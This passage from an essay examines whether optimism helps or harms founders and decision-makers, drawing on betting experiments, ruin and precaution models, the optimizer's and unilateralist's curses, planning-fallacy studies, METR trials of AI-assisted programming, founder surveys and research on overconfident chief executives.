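People who know the odds can still bet too much. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told participants that the coin had a 60 percent chance of landing heads and that winnings were capped, but not that the cap was $250. Betting a constant 10 to 20 percent of their money on heads would have reached the cap about 95 percent of the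 time. Only 21 percent of participants reached it (Haghani and Dewey counted anyone who finished with at least $200), while 28 percent went bust. Eighteen people bet everything on a single flip. The result suggests that a founder with an accurate forecast could still bet too much on it. It is not evidence about optimism, because the participants knew the odds. They may also have been careless with money that was not theirs to begin with.

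### Small risks, repeated

A gambler who always stakes a fraction of his wealth has, in theory, something left after every loss, but some ventures carry a small chance of losing everything on every attempt. If each attempt has a chance r of ruin, the chance of surviving n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 percent, for example, a launch operator has a 90 percent chance of surviving ten launches and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred. An operator who believes the risk is 0.1 percent will put the chance of surviving a hundred launches at 90 percent.

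Experience corrects this error slowly. Fifty launches in a row will avoid disaster 95 percent of the time if the risk per launch is 0.1 percent, and 61 percent of the time if it is 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 39 percent after fifty successes, though an optimist may well treat the same record as proof that the risk is low.

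How much the error matters depends on how long the operator hopes to continue. Suppose each successful launch is worth 1, and the operator could reduce the risk of ruin on each launch from 1 percent to 0.1 percent by giving up half of that value. If the only loss from ruin is the launches that would have followed, an operator who plans ten launches should accept the higher risk, which gives an average total of 9.5 rather than 5.0. An operator who plans to go on indefinitely should choose the lower risk, which gives about 500 rather than 99. Caution is therefore worth more to operators who plan to continue for longer. If ruin also kills passengers or bystanders, the lower risk may be the better choice even for an operator who plans only ten launches.

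### Precaution

The launch example treats a test as something a company either runs or skips, but most precautions come in degrees. Let h be the chance of an accident without any precautions and L the loss if it happens. Precaution x, between 0 and 1, reduces the hazard to h(1 − x) and costs cx²/2, so each extra precaution costs more than the last. A person who believes the hazard is ĥ minimises

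ĥ(1 − x)L + cx²/2

by choosing x = ĥL/c, provided this is no more than 1. Precaution is proportional to the believed hazard, so someone who underestimates the danger by half takes half the precautions.

With illustrative values of h = 0.1, L = 10 and c = 2, a calibrated person chooses x = 0.5 and reduces the hazard to 0.05. A person who believes h is 0.05 chooses x = 0.25, which reduces the hazard to 0.075, though he thinks it is now 0.0375. His average cost, including both accidents and precautions, is 0.8125, compared with 0.75 for the calibrated person.

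The difference of 0.0625 is modest, but it grows with the square of the loss. If the accident would cause a loss of 20, the calibrated person removes the hazard completely and the optimist removes half of it. The difference is then 0.25, four times as large. An attitude that does little harm in a business where accidents cause small losses can therefore do a lot of harm when the same person moves to a business where the losses are large.

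Optimism that makes a founder work harder, as in the effort example, can therefore also make her take fewer precautions. Which effect is larger depends on the stakes. In the effort example, overrating her ability by a quarter brings a gain of about 0.003 on a prize of 1. In the precaution model, underrating the hazard by a quarter leaves her worse off by about 0.016 when the loss is 10, roughly five times the gain in the effort example.

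A person can make one of these errors without the other. A surgeon could overrate her skill and still be very afraid of infection. But when a founder thinks the product is safe mainly because her own team built it, her confidence in the team leads to both errors.

Weak will is usually given as a reason for hopeful false beliefs, but for precautions it is a reason to exaggerate the danger. The burden of a precaution comes now and the accident, if it happens, comes later, so a person with present bias neglects precautions just as he neglects effort. If he gives later harm a weight of β, he chooses x = βĥL/c, which is the right amount when ĥ = h/β. With β = 0.8 and a true hazard of 0.1, the most useful belief is 0.125.

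### Acting on the most hopeful estimate

People can act on optimistic forecasts even when nobody involved is an optimist. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the person should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

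The average disappointment is smaller when some options really are better than others. When neighbouring options differ in true value by 1, it is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but published a correction in 2007 because of an error in their simulation. The person still picks the best option 73 percent of the time, so it can be sensible to choose the option with the highest estimate even though it isn't sensible to believe that estimate.

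A founder who pursues the most promising of thirty ideas has probably overrated it, simply because she chose the one with the highest estimate. She can correct for this by moving every estimate towards the average for similar options, and moving it further when the estimates are less reliable. If ideas differ from one another about as much as her estimates err, she should halve each estimate's distance from the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a statistical method for making corrections of this kind. The correction also combines the inside view with the outside view, since the average has to come from similar cases. A founder who can drop a disappointing idea and try the next one needs the correction less than one who must commit to her first choice.

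A harmful action is more likely to be taken by mistake when several people can each take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and each member estimates the value of an action with some random, unbiased error. If any member can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks the action is worthwhile. Suppose the action is worth −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person will wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time, but in a group of five the chance that at least one person does is 58 percent.

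In the launch example, suppose five companies can each launch the system, and each estimates its chance of safety with an independent error that is typically about ten percentage points. Each company has about a 17 percent chance of estimating it above 0.944 and launching without testing, so the chance that at least one does is about 61 percent. If that launch causes an irreversible loss for everyone, testing by the other four will not make up for it. This is the reverse of Bernardo and Welch's model, in which the group benefits from its overconfident members because they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

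Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members should share their information, vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before acting alone. In a version of their model where true values vary as much as the estimation errors, each of four people should act only if her own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They also describe the opposite problem, in which every member has a veto, so the most pessimistic member decides and the group rejects too many good proposals. An organisation that lets any engineer stop a launch therefore needs to consider both how often objections will be mistaken and how much harm a wrong launch would do.

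The main objection to their argument is that dissidents and inventors have often acted against the judgement of their peers and turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved history overall, but answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra boldness helped. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their concession central to its reply.

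The historical record is probably good evidence about actions whose worst results a society can survive. In 1859, for example, an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, but the country recovered enough for people to learn from the mistake. The record is much weaker evidence about actions that could end in ruin for everyone.

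## Controlled experiments on optimism, effort and results

Psychologists can raise or lower people's expectations at random and compare the results, which separates the effect of confidence from the advantages that make people confident. They can also record forecasts before the work starts and check them against what happens.

### Forecasts about one's own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students in Canada when they would submit their honours theses. Excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later, the students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, and the theses took an average of 55.5 days. Only about 30 percent of students finished by their best estimate. When the researchers told them to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, their forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half met even those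 forecasts.

The forecasts were still useful, because students who named later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor who multiplied every estimate by 1.6 would have been about right on average. Students also trusted their forecasts too much. In another of the experiments, they were on average 84 percent sure of finishing a school project by the time they predicted, but only 44 percent did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, so they do not seem to have been showing off.

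Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud to see how they arrived at such forecasts. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 7 percent were about past projects, and 3 percent were about problems that might come up. Most of the students could remember missing an earlier target, but they tended to blame something temporary, and did so more than when they explained a friend's lateness. An academic who blames an unproductive weekend on visiting in-laws, for example, will expect to do better once they leave.

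Recalling past experience did not correct the error by itself. In a study of 123 students who had one or two weeks to finish an hour-long computer exercise, those who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished were about as optimistic as those who did not. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how they might finish this exercise at their usual time. Students given no reminder predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while those who did both steps predicted 7.0 and took 7.0. Forecasts in this last group were still typically off by about two days, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

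*Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) also found that people who knew they tended to run late were no less optimistic about their current project. However, a structured comparison with past projects reduced the optimistic bias in three of four studies.

Buehler and colleagues also asked observers to predict when the students would finish the computer exercise. The observers knew each student's own forecast and saw the student's plans, past record or both. They predicted 8.5 days on average for work that took 6.8. So people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. The observers were still no more accurate than the students, as their forecasts were off by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students. An outside reviewer who also overestimates the time needed would be most useful where going ahead too early does more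 harm than waiting too long.

### Whether an early forecast speeds up the work

A forecast that is too early could still be useful if it made people finish sooner. The computer exercise gives little support for this, because the students whose forecasts were a day and a half later finished at about the same time as the others.

Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010), in *Finishing on time*, tested the idea directly in four experiments. They led some participants to predict an early finish and others a late one by using anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a figure they have just considered. Early forecasts sped up tasks done in one continuous session, but not tasks that took several sessions. They concluded that a forecast helps people get started, but that its influence fades over a long project.

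Engineering projects take many sessions, so this is evidence against the usual defence of an optimistic launch date. A long project does consist of short tasks, and an early target for one afternoon's work may well help. But a team can set early targets for each afternoon without believing that the whole project will finish early.

### Raising people's hopes at random

Greater optimism did not clearly improve people's scores in an experiment with a mathematics test. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, gave 203 people a short warm-up test, then told a random half that they would probably get 70 percent of the real test right and the other half that they would probably get 30 percent. The hopeful group scored 45.3 percent and the less hopeful group 44.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Observers who knew how the experiment worked, and who could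 win money for accurate guesses, expected 67.3 and 54.9 percent.

Tenney and colleagues got similar results when people guessed strangers' ages from photographs, and when they repeated the mathematics test with students in person.

| Test | Hopeful group expected | Hopeful group scored | Less hopeful group expected | Less hopeful group scored | Observers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 66% | 43% | 44% | 39% | 61% and 47% |
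| Mathematics, online | 68% | 45% | 47% | 44% | 67% and 55% |
| Mathematics, in person | 70% | 54% | 57% | 54% | 76% and 47% |
| Mathematics, online again | 64% | 38% | 48% | 45% | 65% and 50% |

In the last of these tests, the less hopeful group did better. Its members had probably, by chance, been slightly better at mathematics to begin with, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for warm-up scores.

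The less hopeful groups were more realistic than pessimistic. People told they would get 30 percent right did not quite believe it, and their forecasts were only a few points above their scores. The experiments therefore come close to comparing people whose forecasts were about right on average with people who overrated themselves by 16 to 26 points. This tests the founder's defence better than comparing optimists with pessimists would, and the overrating had no detectable benefit. With about a hundred people in each group, the first mathematics test could have missed a real gain of up to seven or eight points, but probably not the twelve-point gain observers expected.

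These tests left little room for persistence, since the mathematics questions had a limit of 90 seconds each. Tenney and colleagues therefore asked 310 people to find the cartoon character Waldo in twelve crowded pictures, and let them search each picture for as long as they liked. They told some people that they would probably do better than 75 percent of test-takers, and the others that they would probably be in the bottom quarter. The hopeful group searched for significantly longer than the less hopeful group, 15.0 minutes on average against 12.4, but did not find significantly more Waldos (5.57 against 5.29). Observers had predicted that the groups would find 8.1 and 6.1. Fradera (2015), in *People are overly optimistic about the benefits of optimism*, summarizes this as about 20 percent more time for 5 percent more success, where observers expected 33 percent more success.

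The less hopeful group found a Waldo about every 2.4 minutes. If the small difference in success was real, the hopeful group found Waldos at a rate of only one every nine minutes during its extra 2.6 minutes. It apparently spent most of that extra time on pictures that people were not going to solve. Someone who greatly overrates her ability in the effort example wastes effort in the same way. Tenney and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment by Bouffard-Bouchard, in which students whose confidence had been raised completed more word problems but did not get more of them right.

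Tenney and colleagues say that optimism obviously helps when it gets people to try something they turn out to be good at, and that it might matter more in a task that depends only on effort. They suspect that people overrate optimism because confident people do tend to succeed, though often because they had better chances to start with.

### Optimism for carrying out, accuracy for choosing

People tend to recommend more optimism for motivating effort than for making decisions. Tenney and colleagues described characters who were investing in a business, applying for an award, recovering from surgery or hosting a party, and asked participants what each character should believe about the chance of success. When the character needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended overestimating the chance by about 8 percentage points. When the character had to make decisions based on the chance,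 participants recommended an estimate within 2 points of the truth, which was not significantly different from accuracy. When participants supplied their own estimates of the true chance, the differences were about 13 points for motivation and 3 for decisions.

These are opinions about what people should believe, and the Waldo experiment suggests that opinions about the benefits of optimism can be badly wrong. But there is evidence that people's beliefs do shift in the way participants recommended. In a 1995 paper, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer had some students weigh the pros and cons of a decision they had not yet made, and others plan the steps of a project they had already chosen. The planners rated themselves more favourably and thought themselves less vulnerable to various risks than the students who were still deciding.

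This partly answers the worry that a team could not move between the two attitudes. People do seem to become more realistic when they still have a decision to make. However, the planners also felt safe from risks unrelated to their projects. An engineer absorbed in building a vehicle may therefore also underrate the chance that it will fail, unless someone makes her treat the launch as a decision she has not yet made. The experiment measured beliefs rather than work, so it does not show that the planners' optimism helped them carry out their plans.

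Gabriele Oettingen, another psychologist, separates expecting success from daydreaming about it. In a 2002 paper, she and Doris Mayer followed German graduates looking for jobs. Those who expected to find one did better, but those who more often had pleasant fantasies about it sent out fewer applications and later had fewer offers and lower salaries. The graduates who expected to do well may simply have been more employable. The result for fantasies is harder to explain that way, although struggling graduates may have daydreamed more.

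Oettingen recommends mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the outcome she wants and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this led people who thought they had a good chance to commit more firmly, and people who thought they had a poor chance to let the goal go. It therefore increases effort without requiring an exaggerated forecast. But it is useful to a founder only if her forecast is accurate, because it could also commit her more firmly to a venture whose prospects she has overrated.

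Some people work well while expecting the worst. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied defensive pessimists, who have usually done well in the past but set low expectations and think through everything that might go wrong. In a 1986 experiment, they told some students that their grades suggested they would do well on a set of puzzles. Defensive pessimists who were told this did worse than those who were not. In a later experiment by Norem and Stacie Spencer, defensive pessimists threw darts most accurately after imagining mistakes and how they would correct them, whereas optimists did best after a relaxation exercise.

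Norem's experiments do not show that everyone should be a pessimist, because the researchers could not assign people to be defensive pessimists and the strategy appears to suit people who are already anxious. But if low expectations help some capable people prepare, effort does not always require optimism, and a company that insists on a confident mood may get less from some of its most careful engineers.

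### Imagining failure in advance

If people forecast badly because they think only about success, an obvious remedy is to have them imagine failure. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tried this with students who had an assignment due within three weeks. Each student gave a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how the work would go. The realistic accounts closely resembled the best cases and mentioned about one possible problem for every two students, while the worst cases averaged almost six each.

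Describing these problems did not change when students expected to finish. Two-thirds finished later than they had predicted. None expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth did. Students found their own worst cases implausible, rating them 4.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.6 for realistic accounts. Outside raters also found the worst cases less plausible, so the students may have been right to disregard some of the more extreme ones. But in a further experiment, people disregarded pessimistic accounts of their own work whether or not the accounts were plausible. They did consider such accounts when predicting how long someone else would take.

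The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem, a version of this exercise for teams. Before a project begins, the members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. This may work better than asking for a worst case, because nobody has to argue about whether failure is plausible and people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

Supporters often claim that this kind of exercise makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The figure goes back to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which examined the number and kinds of reasons people gave but did not establish that the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had students review a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods of criticism did. That would be an improvement if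 the students had been overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether their lower confidence was better calibrated.

The result from Newby-Clark and colleagues suggests that a team might produce an excellent list of possible failures and still keep its launch date. They did not test a premortem, so the result does not show that the method fails. People take bad scenarios more seriously when predicting for others, so it may help to have someone outside the team decide how the list should affect the schedule.

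### Programmers and AI tools

Professionals can also misjudge their own work badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools. The programmers forecast that the tools would reduce the time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when the tools were allowed. After the study, the programmers still thought the tools had reduced the time by 20 percent.

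Economists and machine-learning experts who read about the design predicted even larger time savings, of 39 and 38 percent respectively. They had no tasks of their own in the trial, so wishful thinking about one's own work cannot fully explain the overestimates. The outside view, which bases forecasts on past cases, works only if those cases are similar. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21 and 56 percent, but on artificial programming tasks, and they would have misled anyone who based a forecast on them.

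The slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for programmers who had been in the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits, though both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks for which expectations of AI were highest.

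Those expectations may have been partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. As with the students' theses, people seem better at ranking tasks than at predicting the size of an effect.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff had learned from the gap it had earlier found between belief and measurement, but says they may also have overreacted to it.

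More recent results leave little doubt that AI now speeds up at least some technical work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment did not include anyone working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

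The 2025 trial is still good evidence about self-knowledge. Experienced programmers misjudged even whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, and they were still wrong after doing the work. One likely reason is that a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Similarly, a founder who credits her success to optimism cannot see how her company would have done if her forecasts had been calibrated.

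### Whether the bias is a statistical artefact

Some psychologists doubt that the usual evidence for unrealistic optimism shows a bias. In a 2011 paper, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that studies asking people to compare their own risks with the average person's can make perfectly rational people look optimistic.

Suppose a disease affects 5 percent of people. One person in ten has a 32 percent risk, everyone else has a 2 percent risk, and all know their own risk exactly. Researchers ask them to compare themselves with the average person on a scale from −3, much less likely, to +3, much more likely. Nine in ten answer −1, because their risk is slightly below average, and the rest answer +3, the highest score available. The group's average is −0.6, which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake.

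This criticism applies mainly to rare misfortunes. When the event is rare and good, the same arithmetic makes accurate people look pessimistic. If a few founders are far more likely than the rest to have a huge success, most founders should rate their own chance as below average. So if most rate their chance as above average, the artefact cannot be the reason.

Another dispute concerns how people respond to news. In experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people estimate their risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and estimate again. They usually change their estimates more when the news is better than they expected. Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in 2016 that this method can misclassify the news. For example, a woman may know that about 30 percent of homes in her city are burgled, but put her own risk at 10 percent because she has good locks. If researchers tell her the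 rate is 30 percent, they will count this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate, and may conclude that she ignored it. But she has learned nothing new, so she is right not to change her estimate. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained when they classified the news by people's estimates of the average rate. The two groups still disagree about which analysis is right.

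Neither criticism affects the experiments on finishing times, because those compare each forecast with what happened. Finishing late on average does not by itself show that forecasts were biased. Projects can run very late but cannot finish before they start, so even an unbiased forecaster who names the date she has an even chance of meeting will be too early on average. But she would meet that date half the time, and only about 30 percent of the thesis students met theirs. With 37 students, luck alone would produce a result that low only about once in a hundred times.

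### Short tasks and small stakes

Most of the tasks in these experiments took minutes or hours, and even the theses took only weeks. Optimism might do more good in a five-year project, because people have many more occasions to give up. It might also wear off, since Marray and colleagues' overconfident participants lost some motivation within five rounds. These experiments were too short to show which effect is larger.

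The participants also had little to lose. Tenney and colleagues offered lottery tickets for a $50 bonus. Buehler and colleagues point out that students who missed their own forecasts may have lost little as long as they met the deadline. People might think harder about a forecast if their savings depended on it.

More importantly, every failure in the experiments was reversible. Someone who failed to find Waldo lost a few minutes and turned to the next picture. In the launch example, by contrast, optimism does most of its harm by leading the founder to skip a test before a decision she cannot take back. No participant in the experiments on effort faced such a decision, so the experiments measured a possible benefit of optimism but not its largest possible harm. Researchers could not ethically arrange a failure that ruined participants, so evidence about such failures has to come from real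 ventures, where nobody assigns confidence at random.

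## Surveys and career data on founders

Founders stake far more on their forecasts than the participants in those experiments did, so they have more reason to forecast carefully. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Two-thirds had invested at least $10,000, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. On average, they put their own odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third answered 10. They put the odds for "any business like yours" at 5.9 on average.

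Both figures look high compared with the survival rates of the time. In the earlier research that Cooper and colleagues collected, between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. Similarly, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues (2014) report in *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* that more than half of the 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996 had failed six years later.

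The comparison with survival is loose. Cooper and colleagues did not define success or set a date for it, and a shop sold at a profit after four years counts as a business that changed hands. The typical owner had also been trading for a year, so the sample left out firms that had closed within months. But the gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is harder to explain without overconfidence. Skewed risks can put most members of a group above its average, but they cannot make the members' average chance of success higher than the group's. Unless these owners really had much better businesses than their peers, they overrated themselves.

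Well-prepared owners were hardly more confident than the rest. Nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, explained about 1 percent of the variation in the odds owners gave. Their confidence may have reflected something the survey did not cover, such as a good location. But an investor could have learned almost nothing about a founder's preparation from her confidence.

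These owners gave their odds after committing themselves, and people tend to talk up an option once they have chosen it. The survey therefore shows how founders feel while carrying out a decision, and they may have been more realistic when they made it. In a 1999 experiment, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied the decision itself by having students choose whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. The top-ranked entrants shared $50 and each of the others lost $10, so the entrants lost money as a group once there were more than five too many. Ranks were random in one version and depended on a quiz in another. Åstebro and colleagues report that significantly more students entered when skill decided the ranks, and that these students correctly predicted too many people would enter, so each apparently expected someone else to lose.

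People who are eager to compete do not always overrate themselves, however. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and that overconfidence plays no part. A study found that 700 Chinese entrepreneurs were more willing than 200 other people to enter a contest of skill, but no more likely to overestimate how they would rank. They may have entered because they enjoy competing.

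There is better evidence that founders are generally hopeful people. Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* cites a survey in which 6,000 American entrepreneurs were more likely to be optimistic than similar people. In another American study, people who expected to live longer than actuarial tables predicted were more likely to be entrepreneurs. But in a review of 153 monthly surveys in Sweden, entrepreneurs were more hopeful about the national economy than other people and also more accurate.

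### What happens to optimists who start businesses

The people most hopeful about a venture are the most likely to start it, and this selection can make optimists look like poor managers even when they are not. Suppose everyone is equally good at running a business, and each person has a job paying £2,000 a month and an idea for a business that would actually earn between £1,000 and £3,000 a month, with every amount equally likely. Realists leave their jobs only for ideas worth more than £2,000. Half of them leave, and those who do earn £2,500 on average. Optimists overrate every idea by £500, so they leave for any idea worth more than £1,500. Three-quarters of them leave, and those who do earn £2,250 on average. Their average is lower only because a third of them started businesses that earn less than their old jobs paid.

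de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, found this pattern in a British survey that followed the same households from 1991 to 2008. Each year it asked people whether they expected to be better or worse off in a year's time, and a year later it asked what had happened. The researchers counted people as optimistic if their forecasts were repeatedly too hopeful. They measured this while everyone was still an employee, so a struggling business could not affect the measure. They then compared 618 people who later became self-employed business owners with 7,367 who did not.

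A rise of one standard deviation in optimism made later self-employment about a fifth more likely. Among people who started a business, the same rise was associated with earnings £283 a month lower, or about 20 percent of the average. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32 percent more than those with above-average optimism. The comparison adjusts for what each person had earned as an employee. The £283 estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a monthly loss of anywhere from almost nothing to about £560.

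Bad luck could distort this measure of optimism, because someone who unexpectedly loses a bonus will look like an optimist. But bad luck tends to pass, so unlucky people should earn more later. This may be why, among people who stayed employees, those measured as optimists later earned about 3 percent more. The same effect should raise the later earnings of optimistic business owners, which makes their lower earnings more striking.

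de Meza and colleagues think that optimists mostly earn less because they start businesses they should have passed up. If optimism led to bad management, they argue, realists would do best, whereas earnings fell steadily from the most pessimistic owners to the most optimistic. This test is fairly weak with 618 people, who may be too few to reveal a modest peak in the middle. The same measure of optimism also predicted divorce and heavy smoking, which suggests that it picked up a general habit of discounting bad outcomes.

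The study provides little evidence about founders of giant companies, because a sample of 618 would probably contain none. Of the American businesses founded in 1996, only 175, or about 3 in 10,000, had annual sales above $100 million six years later. Some owners may have accepted lower earnings to work for themselves, but that would not explain why their earlier financial forecasts were too hopeful.

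Hmieleski and Baron (2009), in *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, studied temperament and likewise found that firms run by more optimistic founders grew more slowly in both revenue and employment. *Optimism*, a short account of the study, gives the sample as 207 founders whose firms were 5.7 years old on average. Slow growth is unlikely to explain the founders' optimism, since it would normally make them less hopeful. The link between optimism and slower growth was stronger in fast-changing industries and among founders who had started companies before, so experience does not seem to have corrected the problem.

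One reason may be that optimists learn less from bad news. *Failing to Learn from Failure* reports an experiment with 205 entrepreneurs who received negative feedback on a task. The more optimistic ones were less likely to lower their expectations, and lowered them by less when they did.

Other studies find benefits from optimism. In *Social networks as mediator in entrepreneurial optimism and new venture performance*, a study of 142 Chinese entrepreneurs, the more optimistic founders had better-performing firms, apparently because they knew more people. *Thanks, but No Thanks* also reports rewards for highly optimistic entrepreneurs, who tended to take less outside funding. Kaniel, Massey and Robinson (2010) followed MBA students looking for work and found that optimists received offers sooner than pessimists with similar skills. The optimists put less effort into the search, however, so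 the result supports optimism but not the usual claim that it makes people work harder. A rejection also seldom prevents a job seeker from applying again.

### Inventors who carry on after bad advice

Founders also have to decide when to stop. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment of their ideas. Of those advised to stop, 29 percent kept spending money and 51 percent kept spending time. Optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists after this advice. Follow-up data showed that the extra work produced little or no value.

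Past spending also played a part. An inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000, which looks like the sunk-cost error of continuing because of money that is already gone. Overconfidence, measured by comparing inventors' predicted and actual scores on a general-knowledge test, had no effect. Optimism, a general expectation that things would turn out well, does seem to have kept people going.

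This complicates the view that founders need optimism to persevere. Optimism did make these inventors persevere, but largely on projects that competent outsiders had correctly judged to be poor. Inventors who ignored mistaken advice and succeeded would show optimism at its best, but they must have been rare in this sample, and they are also the most likely to tell their story.

### The failures nobody interviews

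Survivorship bias makes optimism look more profitable than it is. Suppose 1,000 optimistic founders each choose a venture with a 1 percent chance of making $50 million, and 1,000 cautious founders each choose one with a 50 percent chance of making $2 million. Ventures that fail make nothing. The cautious founders earn $1 million on average, and the optimistic founders earn $500,000. But a journalist who interviews everyone who made more than $10 million will meet only optimistic founders, about ten of them.

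Real outcomes are nearly as uneven. In almost three-quarters of some 22,000 venture-funded American start-ups, the founders' shares ended up worth nothing. Their average value was still $5.8 million because a few companies sold for billions.

Researchers can make a version of the same mistake when they study only firms that still exist. By the time a group of firms is 5.7 years old, about half have closed. If the most reckless optimists failed early, Hmieleski and Baron's sample would make optimists look better than they are. But optimists may also keep open weak firms that a realist would have closed, which would lower the optimists' average. The British study avoids most of this problem by measuring optimism before anyone started a business.

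### Overconfident chief executives

The best evidence in favour of confident leaders comes from large companies. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) studied large public companies from 1980 to 1994 and found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with an increase of about 25 to 35 percent in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh (2012) found that between 1993 and 2003 such executives invested more in innovation and achieved more for a given research budget. This held only in innovative industries, and their companies' share prices were more volatile.

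Both teams inferred executives' beliefs from their stock options rather than asking them, using a method developed by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate. Suppose an executive has the right to buy company shares at $10 and they now trade at $20. She can use the option, take the $10 gain and invest it elsewhere. If she waits, she may gain more, but if the price falls back to $10 she will get nothing. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would usually take the money. The researchers classed executives as overconfident if they held valuable options long after they were free to use them. Hirshleifer and colleagues also used the words journalists chose to describe each executive.

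An executive might hold options for other reasons:

- She may know that the laboratory is about to produce something valuable. In that case the coming patents explain her confidence. Malmendier and Tate found that executives who held on did not generally beat the market by doing so, which counts against this as the usual explanation.
- She may be rich enough not to mind the risk, or may want to reassure shareholders, who could read a sale as a bad sign.
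- Her company must already have done well. If the shares had fallen to $5, she would have had no valuable option to hold, and the method could not have identified her as overconfident, however deluded she was. The researchers can adjust for past share prices, but probably not for everything that made those companies successful.

Even a perfect measure of an executive's confidence in the share price would reveal little about whether the executive overrates a product's safety or a project's speed. Different kinds of overconfidence can also have different effects. In an experiment that Åstebro and colleagues describe, students and managers ran a virtual ice-cream stand. Those who were too sure that their knowledge was accurate tried fewer new strategies and made less profit.

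The patent results, which two teams found in different periods, are still the strongest reason to think that confident leaders can be useful. But they concern companies that could absorb a failed research project and start another. A patent count also leaves out any harm that an invention might do to people outside the company.

### Who pays when a founder is wrong

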